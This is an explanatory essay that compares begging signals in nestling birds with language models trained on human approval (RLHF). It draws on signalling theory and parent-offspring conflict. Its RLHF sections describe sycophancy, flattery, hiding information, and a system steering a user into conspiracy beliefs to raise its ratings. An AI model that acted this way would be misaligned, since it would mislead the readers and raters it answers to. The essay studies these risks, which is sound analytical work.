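# Begging signals and approval-trained models: when a learner can shape its evaluator's response

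## Begging chicks and models trained on approval

Begging is the posturing, gaping and calling that young animals use to solicit food from a caregiver. Most research on it concerns nestling birds, but the behaviour is widespread. *Gimme, Gimme, Gimme!*, a Science News feature on the field, describes meerkat pups, which call faster and louder when the adult they are trailing finds a scorpion, and burying-beetle larvae, which wave at their parents. Parents can see and hear this display but cannot see how hungry their young are, and biologists have spent decades asking how reliably the display indicates hunger.

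Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model, a program that generates text, to produce outputs that people prefer. OpenAI made the method famous with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one of a larger set of techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

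A begging chick and a language model trained on approval both produce the evidence used to judge them. Signalling theory is the study of when such evidence stays informative. Biologists developed much of it to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail, and then applied it to begging in nestlings.

### A feeding visit

Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, filmed 24 broods of spotless starlings in nest boxes in central Spain. The chicks were six days old, an age when they get nearly all their food by begging and do not yet shove each other much. In a typical visit, the parent enters with food in its bill, and the chicks gape, stretch upwards and call, some sooner than others. The parent puts the food into one open mouth, on average 3.8 seconds after entering, and leaves after about 16 seconds.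 In 93.5% of visits it fed only once, so the other chicks got nothing. *Size matters but hunger prevails*, a study of blue tits, also reports that parents deliver one item at a time and that begging dies down quickly once a chick has the food.

Each starling chick received food about every 16.6 minutes at the early-morning peak, though individual intervals ranged from three seconds to more than three hours. The average over the whole day was closer to an hour.

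Researchers usually score the chick's posture on a five-level scale:

- 0: the chick does not beg.
- 1: it gapes with its neck bent and its body flat.
- 2: it gapes with its neck stretched out, body still flat.
- 3: it gapes with its neck stretched and lifts its body off the nest floor, leaning back.
- 4: it stretches fully, back vertical, and sometimes flaps its wings.

Starling chicks that had waited longer for food started begging earlier and begged at higher levels, but the display gives a parent much less information about hunger than this might suggest. The parents favoured whichever chick begged first, almost regardless of its posture. A higher posture improved the odds for chicks that started later. Heavier chicks and those in well-placed parts of the nest also did better.

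That pattern is an example of a response rule, the mapping from what a receiver perceives to what it gives. The rule can be complex and can differ between parents. In *Passive and active parental food allocation in a songbird*, Parejo-Pulido, Pérez-Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) set up small broods of similar-sized pied flycatchers and gave half the chicks vitamin E, which altered their condition in a way parents could not judge directly from size. They tested whether parents feed passively, reacting to the nearest and strongest stimulus, or actively compare the chicks and correct for advantages such as a good position. Fathers chose by position and by who begged first. Mothers seemed to weigh posture together with begging order, position and the vitamin treatment. Flycatcher parents also sometimes put prey into a chick's mouth and pull it out again before deciding whom to feed, which may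 be a way of checking the chick. The researchers suspect that the sexes use different rules because they face different time pressures.

### One round of RLHF

A developer starts with a model that has already learned to produce text and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers. In the next stage the model goes by the name of policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to a task small enough to follow in detail, the writing of short summaries of Reddit posts. One round went roughly like this:

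1. The team took a post and drew several summaries of it, some from the current policy and others from sources such as an earlier version of the model or the person who wrote the post.
2. A hired rater read the post and a pair of summaries and picked the better one. The published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons.
3. The team fitted a reward model to the comparisons. This is a second network, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, *r*.
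4. The policy wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely.

The reward model learns to turn scores into predictions about raters. If summaries A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))).

Equal scores predict an even split. A 1-point lead for A predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and a 2-point lead about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, because the raters only made comparisons.

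In the last step the policy does not simply maximise *r*. The quantity it maximises, for a post *x* and a summary *y*, is

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)],

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the summary, π₀ is the probability that the model gave it before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty grows as the policy comes to favour text that the original model would rarely have written. One purpose is to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was fitted, since its scores are less trustworthy elsewhere.

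Raters preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Approval therefore carried information about quality in this task. The team trained its raters closely because an earlier project had produced summaries that raters liked and researchers did not. Approval was still a noisy measure, as raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

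As Lambert points out, a comparison also shows only that the chosen answer is better than the alternatives offered. The rater still picks one when all of them are wrong.

Developers usually train a model over more than one round, and production teams keep revising the preference data and reward models as they go, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)*. Another language model can replace the human rater, and so can the user, since many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes a ChatGPT update of 25 April 2025 in which the company used those clicks as an additional reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.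 Unlike paid raters, users have not been trained to judge answers, and the answers they judge are often about their own ideas.

Developers now reward models for passing automated checks as well as for gaining human approval. A program can often check results in mathematics and code. Human preferences matter most where no such check exists, and Lambert reports that leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

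### Signals and cues

A parent learns from a chick's weight as well as from its begging, but biologists classify the two differently. In *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, Smit (2016) defines a signal as an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the receivers' response also evolved. A push is not a signal because, although it moves another animal, that animal has not evolved to respond to pushes. A cue is not a signal either, because receivers have evolved to use it but it did not evolve to benefit or persuade them. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, describe a cue as a trait that has not evolved for the purpose of conveying information. By these definitions, a chick's body size is a cue, while its gape and calls are signals.

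A cue can become a signal once others react to it. A dog has to bare its teeth to bite, so an opponent that noticed the bared teeth could get out of the way. Once opponents reacted like this, selection could favour baring the teeth as a threat, whether or not a bite followed.

A property of text can change in a similar way. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, summaries grew longer under feedback training, and for the larger of their two models, length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the model trained by imitation alone. Before feedback training, length was at most a cue, since a longer summary has room to cover more of the post. Afterwards, the policy wrote longer summaries partly because longer summaries had scored well. The biological definition does not fit perfectly, because human reading habits did not develop in response to language models. But the part that matters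 most for approval training still applies, which is that the response to a feature explains why the signaller produces it.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| | In the nest | In approval training |
|---|---|---|
| Signaller | The chick | The policy |
| Hidden state | Usually hunger or some other need | Whether the answer is accurate and useful |
| Signal | Posture, gaping, calls | The text: its claims, length, tone and air of confidence |
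| Receiver | The parent | A rater, a user, or a reward model fitted to their judgements |
| Response | Food | A preference, a click or a score |
| What changes the signal | Natural selection over generations, and learning in the nest | Gradient updates, small changes to the policy's parameters that make rewarded outputs more likely |

Nothing in the table requires an intention to inform or deceive. Selection can spread a begging style because of how parents respond to it, and gradient updates can strengthen a turn of phrase because of how evaluators respond to it.

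The two entries in the hidden-state row differ because a chick usually signals need, while a rater wants to reward quality. A parent with enough food for the whole brood does well to feed the hungriest chick, whereas a rater tries to approve the best answer. The incentives also differ. A full chick benefits less from a meal than a hungry one does, so it has less reason to put effort into begging. A high score has the same effect on the policy whether the answer was right or wrong.

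*Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* (Caro, Griffin and colleagues, 2016) pooled data on 143 species. In species where parents normally raise the whole brood, chicks in poor long-term condition beg more. The study found no general link between condition and begging in species whose broods commonly lose some chicks. When food is short, parents pay less attention to begging and more to body size and to features such as mouth colour, which can reflect a chick's quality. In 17 of the 61 species with suitable data, parents did not favour the chicks that begged most. Hoopoe mothers, for example, sometimes push food into the beak of a large, silent chick while its smaller siblings keep begging. For a rater trying to pick out good answers, parents that use such cues may be a better model than the starling that feeds whichever chick begs first.

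The other difference is kinship. A parent and its chick have a relatedness of 1/2, so a given gene in one has an even chance of being present in the other by descent. A chick that exhausts its parent therefore harms relatives who carry many of its own genes. Chicks still ask for more than the parent should give, but kinship limits how much they gain by it. A policy has no comparable stake in the rater. The penalty in the RLHF objective keeps the policy close to an earlier version of itself, but does not protect the person reading the answer. Developers can try to include that person's interests in the reward, but some evaluator then has to recognize those interests and score them correctly.

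### Two senses of shaping a response

A signaller can get a better response from an evaluator without changing the evaluator's response rule. If a starling parent feeds the first chick to gape, a chick that gapes sooner gets more food under the same rule. RLHF works this way while the policy trains against a finished reward model. The reward model's parameters are fixed, so any rise in score comes from text that better fits the existing scoring function.

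A signaller can also change the evaluator's rule, so that the evaluator responds differently to the same thing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. In their model, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state (preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change. In their example, Bob does not at first want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points when it shows him one, because he rates it by his original preferences, but seeing it turns him into a believer who awards 100 points for each further one. The system's total is back to zero after two steps and positive from the third. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at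 least three steps ahead.

Standard RLHF gives less room for this sort of investment. Each prompt and answer form a complete episode, as Lambert explains, so the policy gets no later reward for influencing a rater now. But the answer can still influence the rater before they score it. Carroll and colleagues note that raters judge an output after reading it, and that training may therefore favour flattery, an authoritative manner or hiding information. Long conversations and returning users make later rewards possible again. So does refitting the reward model between rounds, because any shift in the raters' standards then carries over into the next reward model.

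With real evaluators, it can be hard to tell which of the two has happened, because approval rises either way. One check is to have the same people judge old answers again. If their verdicts on the old answers stay the same while the new answers score higher, the policy has found better ways to satisfy the existing rule. If their verdicts on the old answers have also changed, the rule has changed, though this check alone can't show whether the policy's answers changed it.

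## Conflict of interest between signaller and receiver

In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers explained why natural selection favours nestlings that ask for more food than the parent does best to give. His argument rests on four premises:

1. Food for one chick costs its siblings something. They may be in the same nest, or they may be chicks that the parents would otherwise have the strength to raise next year.
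2. A parent is equally related to all its young, so it does best to give the next mouthful to whichever of them gains most from it.
3. A chick is more closely related to itself than to its siblings. Its relatedness is 1 to itself, 1/2 to a full sibling and 1/4 to a half sibling, which shares only one of its parents.
4. Selection weighs effects on relatives by relatedness. William Hamilton had shown this a decade earlier, and biologists call it kin selection.

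A chick behaves as if a full sibling's losses mattered half as much as its own gains, and a half sibling's losses a quarter as much, whereas a parent behaves as if the gains and losses of all its chicks mattered equally.

### A worked example

Suppose that an amount of food *x* adds 4√*x* to a chick's prospects of surviving to breed, in some convenient unit, and takes *x* from the combined prospects of its siblings. The square root means that early mouthfuls help more than later ones. The parent weighs both effects equally, so its best amount maximises

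4√*x* − *x*.

The derivative is 2/√*x* − 1, which is zero at *x* = 4. The chick discounts its siblings' loss by its relatedness to them, *r* (here not the reward model's score), so its best amount maximises

4√*x* − *rx*.

The derivative is now 2/√*x* − *r*, which is zero at *x* = 4/*r*².

| Who decides | Weight on siblings' loss | Best *x* | Chick's gain | Siblings' loss | Net result for the parent |
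|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Chick with full siblings | 1/2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Chick with half siblings | 1/4 | 64 | 32 | 64 | −32 |
| Unrelated chick | 0 | no limit | | | |

When the chicks are full siblings, parent and chick agree that the chick should get the first 4 units, and neither gains from any beyond 16. They disagree about the units in between, each of which takes more from the siblings than it gives the chick, but less than twice as much. At 16 units, the chick's total gain equals its siblings' total loss, so the parent would do just as well to give it nothing.

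For a chick unrelated to its nestmates, such as a cuckoo, the derivative is 2/√*x*, which is positive however large *x* is. Its nestmates' losses therefore don't limit the best amount for it to take, though its appetite and the effort of begging still might.

### Why a parent's power does not settle the matter

The example gives the amount each party would choose, but not the amount the chick gets. A parent is bigger than its young and holds the food, so perhaps it gets its way. The economist Gary Becker made a similar argument about human families, also in 1974. In his rotten-kid theorem, a benevolent head of household is rich enough to make gifts to every child. Suppose a selfish child can gain $10 by an act that costs a sibling $15. The act leaves the family $5 poorer, and the head shifts gifts from the selfish child to the sibling until the selfish child is worse off too. A selfish child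 therefore does best by maximising the family's total income.

Bergstrom and Bergstrom (2000), in *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?*, compare this theorem with a parallel dispute in biology. Economists had already found that Becker's result depends on special assumptions, and that a child able to move first may extract more than the parent would choose to give. In biology, one of Richard Alexander's two arguments for the parent's side was that a gene for selfishness in the young harms its carriers later, when they have selfish young of their own. Richard Dawkins replied, and Alexander came to agree, that this harm is real but too small, since selection still favours selfishness whenever the gain is at least half of what close relatives lose.

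Alexander's other argument was that parents are bigger and stronger. Dawkins pointed out that the young know things about their own condition that the parent can only guess at. Amotz Zahavi suggested that they could also blackmail the parent by screaming, which risks attracting predators, until it feeds them.

Bergstrom and Bergstrom modelled this blackmail in sheep. A ewe has one lamb this year and another next year. Longer nursing raises the first lamb's chance of survival and lowers the second's. The best weaning age for the ewe maximises the sum of the two survival probabilities. The best age for the first lamb is later, because it discounts its sibling's survival by their relatedness. The first lamb's strategy is to bleat until a wolf comes if its mother refuses it milk before a certain age, so a ewe that insists on her own preferred age loses that lamb.

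The outcome depends on how the two behaviours are inherited. If mutations alter either the lamb's demands or the mother's offers, but never both at once, any weaning age between the mother's optimum and the lamb's can persist. A lamb that demands more than its mother offers gets eaten, so mutations that raise lambs' demands or lower mothers' offers don't spread. If a single gene controls behaviour both in lambhood and in motherhood, only the mother's preferred age is stable, because a gene that produces firm mothers and undemanding lambs can invade any other population. If separate, independently inherited genes control the two behaviours, that combination is sure to spread only if it more than doubles the lambs' survival.

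Although its sheep are very simple and a lamb that bleats itself to death is an extreme case, the model is enough to show that strength and control of the food do not guarantee that the parent wins. Field data do not easily establish parental control either. Many studies had taken the link between begging and feeding as evidence that parents control who eats, but Royle, Parker and Hartley (2002) argued in *Begging for control* that the same data also fit models in which chicks control who eats by competing with each other.

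### Does begging get less reliable as conflict grows?

Species differ in how much conflict their families contain, so comparing species can test Trivers's argument about conflict within a family. Caro, West and Griffin (2016), in *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds*, compared 60 species using the results of 108 earlier studies. They measured honesty as the correlation between how intensely chicks beg and how much they need. They found weaker correlations in species where chicks compete with nestmates, where the parents are likely to breed again, and where parents often die or change partners, so that later young are only half siblings.

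Oxford University's press release on the work, *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings* (2016), lists shearwaters and albatrosses, long-lived seabirds that keep one mate, among the most honest. It lists blackbirds and great tits, which have larger broods and tend to change mates, among the least honest.

This measure is not quite what Trivers's argument predicts. Suppose food is worth *n*√*x* to a chick, with *n* larger for hungrier chicks. The parent's best amount is then *n*²/4 and the chick's is *n*²/(4*r*²), where *r* is the chick's relatedness to its siblings. A chick with full siblings therefore does best with four times what the parent would choose to give, however hungry it is. If every chick begged for that amount, begging would still track hunger perfectly, and a parent could in principle divide by four. The weaker correlations therefore suggest something beyond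 every chick exaggerating by the same factor, such as well-fed chicks begging as hard as hungry ones.

The finding about nestmates has held up well. Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, accepted it as convincing and disputed only the finding about relatedness. They argued that divorce should make no difference, because each parent goes on to raise half siblings with a new partner, and two sets of half siblings are worth as much to the chick as one set of full siblings. They also re-ran the test without divorce, using only the chance that both parents survive to the next season. The difference in honesty between species with high and low parental survival was 0.026 (standard error 0.098), indistinguishable from zero. Because pairs that stay together tend to have smaller clutches, they also suspected that the apparent effect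 of relatedness was partly an effect of competition.

Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness*, answered that the argument about divorce counts chicks that the begging did not affect. A chick that begs for less leaves each parent with a benefit *B* to pass on to later young. If the parents stay together, full siblings receive 2*B*, which is worth 2*B* × 1/2 = *B* to the chick. If they separate, half siblings receive 2*B*, which is worth 2*B* × 1/4 = *B*/2 to the chick. The new partners' contributions are irrelevant because the chick's restraint did not cause them. In their simple model, a chick's optimal share of its parents' resources rises from two thirds when parents never divorce to eight ninths when they always do.

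Levin and colleagues seem right about the theory. They also note that the original analysis controlled for brood size, which weakens the worry about clutches. Bebbington and Kingma had also suggested that birds might breed more successfully after a divorce, which would make up for the lower relatedness. Success would have to at least double to cancel the effect, but it rose by an average of 37% in a sample of 15 species. A separate check on 15 species that accounted for this benefit still linked divorce and parental death to less honest begging, though the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.0476).

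The result for parental survival is harder to dismiss. By the same calculation, when one parent dies and the other breeds again, only the survivor passes on its *B*, which is worth *B*/4 to the chick. Death should therefore reduce honesty at least as much as divorce does. Levin and colleagues reply that divorce and death did not differ significantly in the original data, but that is weak evidence that death has an effect of its own. Competition between nestmates is a much better supported cause of unreliable begging than relatedness.

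Other tests of whether relatedness affects begging also disagree. Briskie, Naugler and Leech (1994), in *Begging intensity of nestling birds varies with sibling relatedness*, concluded that begging can intensify when females mate with several males or when brood parasites lay in the nest, since both lower the relatedness among nestmates. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other species' nests, so their chicks grow up with unrelated nestmates and should beg most intensely. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) found that shiny cowbirds did beg more intensely than the young of their thrush hosts, but brown-headed cowbirds did not beg significantly more than yellow warblers. Rivers et al. (2013) reared cowbirds and red-winged blackbirds, a closely related species that raises its own young, in the same kinds of foster nest and found that the cowbirds begged no more intensely than the blackbirds.

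Cowbirds of both species begged harder when they needed food more, as Lichtenstein and Dearborn also found. A relatedness of zero removes one limit on begging, but a chick can have other reasons to beg less when it is full.

### Selection without intention

An obvious objection to applying any of this to language models is that a model does not want approval in the way a chick wants food, so it has no interests that could conflict with those of the person who rates it.

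Trivers's argument doesn't depend on what the chick wants. Bergstrom and Bergstrom derive the discount on siblings' losses by counting copies of a gene, without assuming that the animals know about genes or care about their siblings. For example, a rare gene might make first-born lambs nurse for longer. Half its carriers are first-borns, who all gain. The other half are second-borns, who lose only if their elder sibling also carried the gene. The probability of that equals the relatedness between them. The gene spreads if the first-borns' gain exceeds the second-borns' loss multiplied by that probability.

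Gradient updates strengthen whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not anything in the network represents a wish to be liked. "Conflict of interest" is shorthand here for a gap between what training reinforces and what would serve the receiver. A policy might also come to reason about its evaluator, but the gap can arise without that.

Being unable to reason can even help a signaller. A rational lamb would not keep bleating until a wolf ate it, so a rational mother would ignore its threat to do so. Bergstrom and Bergstrom tell a story about the economist Arthur Robson, who as a boy threatened to hold his breath until his mother bought him an ice cream. She refused, and he came to no harm. A lamb's threat is credible, however, if its genes fix its response.

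### What takes the place of relatedness in training

Relatedness makes some of the siblings' losses count against the gene that caused them. In approval training, the evaluator's losses count against a behaviour only to the extent that the reward includes them, and *w* is the share it includes.

The food example also applies to a model's answers. Let *x* be how firmly an answer commits to one conclusion. A firmer answer is easier to act on, a benefit to the reader of 4√*x*, but it also misleads more often, a harm of *x*. The reader does best at *x* = 4. Suppose the rater sees all of the benefit but only a share *w* of the harm. Training then pushes *x* towards 4/*w*², just as selection pushes the chick towards 4/*r*². If the reward reflects half the harm, *x* moves towards 16, where the answer is no more useful to the reader than no answer at all. If it reflects none, only the penalty for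 straying from the original model limits *x*. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how quickly the reader's net benefit can disappear when the rater sees only part of the harm.

The conflict of interest between a policy and its reader is in one respect worse than that between a chick and its parents. A meal that helps a chick also helps its parents' genes, so their interests align up to a point. A reader gains nothing from a high score itself. When a feature pleases raters but does the reader no good, as with empty flattery, the best amount for the reader is zero, so any amount that raises the policy's score is too much.

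Relatedness also varies much less than *w* from one kind of harm to another. Harm to a full sibling counts for half, whether the sibling starves or catches cold. In training, a garbled sentence lowers the rater's approval at once, so *w* is close to 1 for that kind of fault. It may be close to 0 for a wrong figure that the rater does not check, or for bad advice whose effects appear a month later. Harm to people outside the conversation counts only if the developer tells raters to look for it or builds a separate check into the reward.

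The candidate answers that a rater compares often come from the same policy, but this kinship between answers does not protect the reader. The update strengthens whatever distinguished the winning answer, and the reader's loss affects the update only if it affected which answer won.

The developer's power over the policy does not remove the conflict either. A developer can rewrite the policy's parameters, while a ewe has no such control over her lamb. But Becker's head of household keeps selfish children in line by seeing how much each act hurt the family and adjusting the gifts afterwards. A rater who cannot tell that an answer is wrong has no basis for such an adjustment. Sheep escape the conflict because the genes that make a lamb demanding are later carried by parents that have to cope with demanding lambs. This does not happen to a policy, which never has to rely on its own answers as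 the reader does. Using a copy of the policy as the judge does not by itself change this, because the copy does not bear the reader's losses either.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens when people reward some kinds of conduct and not others. Many copies of an agent each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two choices, the same one for every copy, and only the copies that made it reproduce. Suppose it rewards the task 80% of the time. Copies that always choose the task do well until the first generation that rewards conduct, when they all die out. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, even though each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

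That exact split probably does not carry over to standard RLHF. It depends on all copies facing the same outcome and on the losers vanishing, whereas training that maximises average reward would push a single policy towards choosing the task every time. The broader result is more useful here. In the model, agents that learn from experience come to match whatever their environment rewards, which counts as alignment only if the environment rewards good conduct.

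Brennan and colleagues also examine a policy that gives the task and the rule fixed weights. As the task becomes more valuable, the policy chooses it more often, even in situations where people never reward that choice. A fixed *w* has a similar weakness. If the benefit in the example doubles from 4√*x* to 8√*x*, the reader's best amount rises from 4 to 16, but the policy's target with *w* at one half rises from 16 to 64.

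Further training can also undo what an agent has learned. When Brennan and colleagues take an agent that has learned its trade-offs from human rewards (a "socialised" agent) and move it into an environment that rewards only task completion, each new experience pushes it back towards the task. If the agent learns from all its past experience, longer socialisation takes proportionally longer to reverse. An agent with limited memory is more vulnerable. Their experiments used small neural networks and do not establish that deployed language models behave this way. Still, the weight a policy gives to its readers' losses can change with the next round of training, whereas a chick's relatedness to its siblings is fixed for life.

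## Honesty and information: how much a begging display reveals

Caro, West and Griffin compared the honesty of begging in 60 species using the correlation between begging and need. A positive correlation shows that begging varies with need, but a parent could still learn very little from any one display. The result also depends on what researchers count as need. The chick that has waited longest for a meal, the chick in the worst long-term condition and the chick that would gain most from the next mouthful may all be different chicks.

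### Separating, pooling and hybrid equilibria

A signalling equilibrium is a combination of signals and responses in which neither party would gain by changing its own behaviour alone. *Signalling among Relatives II. Beyond the Tower of Babel* (Lachmann and Bergstrom, 1998) works through a case in which a young animal is equally likely to be desperate, needy or healthy. A relative, such as its parent, may be hungry or well fed, and has one item of food that it either hands over or eats.

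The same family can reach any of four equilibria, depending on which signals are available and what they cost. The table uses invented signals to illustrate them, and adds an example of a hybrid equilibrium, which Lachmann and Bergstrom leave aside.

| Equilibrium | Desperate | Needy | Healthy | What the parent can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | Loud call | Soft call | Silence | The exact state |
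| Partial pooling | Loud call | Loud call | Silence | Whether the chick is healthy |
| Partial pooling | Loud call | Silence | Silence | Whether the chick is desperate |
| Full pooling | Silence | Silence | Silence | Nothing |
| Hybrid | Loud call | Loud call | Loud call some of the time | A silent chick is healthy; a calling one probably isn't |

When chicks with different levels of need make the same call, a parent cannot tell them apart and does best to treat each one as the average caller. This can hurt the chicks that are worst off. In the separating equilibrium, where each level of need has its own call, even a hungry parent gives its food to a desperate chick. If desperate and needy chicks make the same call, the average caller is not desperate enough for a hungry parent to give up its food, so the parent keeps it.

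Desperate and healthy chicks cannot share a signal while moderately needy chicks use a different one. The benefit of food falls steadily as a chick's condition improves, so a signal that is the best choice for both desperate and healthy chicks is also the best choice for those in between.

In a hybrid equilibrium, healthy chicks sometimes give the same call as needier chicks. If they do so a third of the time in the example above, a calling chick has a 1 in 7 chance of being healthy, compared with 1 in 3 before it called. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated a simpler game with two states of need, in which both fully honest and hybrid signalling were possible. The simulated populations were far more likely to evolve hybrid signalling.

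Begging correlates positively with need in every equilibrium in the table except full pooling. A positive correlation therefore doesn't show whether parents get complete information about need or only a rough indication of it.

### Measuring the information in starling begging

Redondo and Parejo-Pulido tried to settle this for spotless starlings by measuring how much of a parent's uncertainty about hunger the display removes. If the possible states have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the uncertainty in bits is

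*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

For two equally likely states, such as hungry and full, this comes to exactly 1 bit. Suppose a signal indicates the right state 60% of the time. After seeing it, the parent should give one state a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4, which leaves

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.971 bits.

A signal that is right 60% of the time removes 2.9% of the uncertainty, one that is right 75% of the time removes 19%, and one that is right 90% of the time removes 53%. Even a small reduction can matter. If a parent has two chicks and uses the 60% signal to pick the hungrier one, it will choose correctly 60 times in 100, instead of 50 by guessing.

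In the 24 wild broods, the researchers scored 934 feedings and used the time since a chick's last meal as their main measure of hunger. Chicks that had waited longer begged earlier and stretched higher, but waiting time explained only 5.6% of the variance in begging order and 7.8% of the variance in posture. Knowing the begging order reduced uncertainty about waiting time by 0.4 to 0.7%, knowing posture reduced it by 2.4 to 2.6%, and knowing both reduced it by 3.3 to 4.1%.

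These percentages depend heavily on how finely the researchers divided waiting time. Their figures imply about 100 groups, which makes the starting uncertainty about 6.6 bits. A signal that showed without error whether a chick was in the hungrier half of the sample would therefore remove only 1 bit, or 15%. Fine groups can also inflate the percentage. In the laboratory, sorting the timing of postures into percentiles gave reductions in uncertainty of 42% to 99.6%, although hunger explained at most 6.4% of the variance in those timings. There were only 298 laboratory displays, so each percentile contained three at most, and chance alone could make a percentile look informative.

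Other results from the study better support the view that begging is a coarse signal. The waiting times of chicks in different postures overlapped by 76% on average, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 100% (identical). Even between the lowest and highest begging postures, waiting times overlapped by 64%.

For the laboratory tests, they took two chicks from each of 25 nests, played them a recording of a parent's feeding call, and filmed their response 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. The chicks reached a full stretch, the highest posture, in 19%, 36% and 48% of displays respectively. If the three waiting times are equally likely beforehand, those shares imply the following probabilities:

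| Time since last meal | Before the display | After a full stretch | After a lower posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 33% | 18% | 41% |
| 60 minutes | 33% | 35% | 32% |
| 90 minutes | 33% | 47% | 26% |

A full stretch is evidence of a long wait and anything less is evidence of a short one, but neither changes the probability of a 60-minute wait much. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido also found that posture in the wild broods was most reliable at the extremes of hunger.

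The starling chicks usually went straight to their highest posture and then sank back through the lower ones. Much of their time in middle postures was therefore part of relaxing, and they did not use these postures to signal intermediate hunger.

The researchers trained a classifier to guess a chick's waiting time from its display, adding features in roughly the order that a parent would encounter them. Accuracy rose sharply with the first two, how soon the chick called and how high it stretched. Most later features brought only small gains, and calls added little beyond their timing. The length of the whole display did help, but laboratory displays lasted 13 seconds on average, and wild parents usually hand over the food within about four. Parents stay in the nest for longer than that, so they could still use the rest of the display to decide how much food to bring later.

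Redondo and Parejo-Pulido conclude that starling begging fits a partial pooling equilibrium, or a display that serves mainly to attract attention. A parent that brings one item per visit has little need for more detail, because it only has to find a chick hungrier than the others. Parents can do this well when the difference in hunger is large. *Size matters but hunger prevails* describes an experiment in which two chicks from each blue tit brood of 8 to 14 went without food for 90 minutes, then received 66% of the food over the next two feedings.

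### Hunger, need and quality

Waiting time measures hunger, but the dominant theory of begging concerns need. Mock, Dugas and Strickler (2011), in *Honest begging*, distinguish three states that begging might indicate:

- **Need:** how much the chick's prospects would improve if the parent fed it.
- **Quality:** how good the chick's prospects already are, in which case the strongest chicks should beg most.
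- **Hunger:** how much the chick wants food at that moment. Parents would then use other information, such as the chicks' size and the cost of finding food, to decide which young to invest in.

A chick can be very hungry and still have no need for food, in the sense that eating would not increase its evolutionary fitness. Caro and colleagues point out in their survey of 143 species that food adds nothing to the fitness of a fatally ill chick, because it will not live to breed.

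In *On the meaning of hunger and behavioral control*, a commentary on the paper by Mock and colleagues, Kölliker explains why hunger is usually a poor proxy for need. Parents feed their young repeatedly, and each meal changes how hungry a chick is, which quickly hides any link between hunger and long-term benefit. If a parent fed its young only once, the hungriest would often gain most. Mock and colleagues had called for a moratorium on experiments that make chicks hungry and record how they beg. Kölliker thought this went too far, because the experiments do measure a real trait, which is how strongly a chick's begging responds to recent food. Hinde and Godfray (2011), in *Quality, need, or hunger; begging the question*, welcomed the debate but argued that most of the evidence still favours need.

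Caro and colleagues' analysis, which left out hunger experiments, suggests that what chicks signal depends on the species and the signal. In species that usually raise the whole brood, chicks in poor condition tend to beg more, which fits the need account. Where some chicks usually die, those in better condition tend to have more intense physical signals, such as mouth colour, which fits the quality account. Mouth colour can also reflect hunger, at least in canaries, whose chicks' mouths get redder as they grow hungrier over 40 minutes.

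Some of the apparent noise in the starling study may therefore be information about something other than the time since a chick's last meal. After the same wait, smaller chicks stretched higher than larger ones, and chicks in larger broods stretched higher than those in smaller broods. A parent might learn from this which chicks have been getting less food for days. A test of how well posture predicts the time since the last meal would miss that information.

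### Scramble competition

Hunger, begging and feeding could also be correlated without parents judging how hungry their chicks are. In scramble competition, the young compete to determine who gets the food, and the parent feeds whichever chick presents the strongest stimulus. Royle and colleagues pointed out that scramble models make the same three main predictions as honest signalling models. A hungry chick gains more from a meal, so it has more reason to compete hard. It begs more and gets more food, as it would if the parent chose by need.

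Many observations that seem to show whether parents or chicks control feeding do not settle the question. When parents favoured larger chicks that behaved no differently from smaller ones, some researchers took this as a sign of parental choice, but Parejo-Pulido and colleagues note that a larger chick is also a larger stimulus. Competition for the best position in the nest is not clearly under the chicks' control either, since parents may decide which positions are worth having. Most songbirds bring one item per visit, so an observer seldom sees a parent compare several chicks before feeding one.

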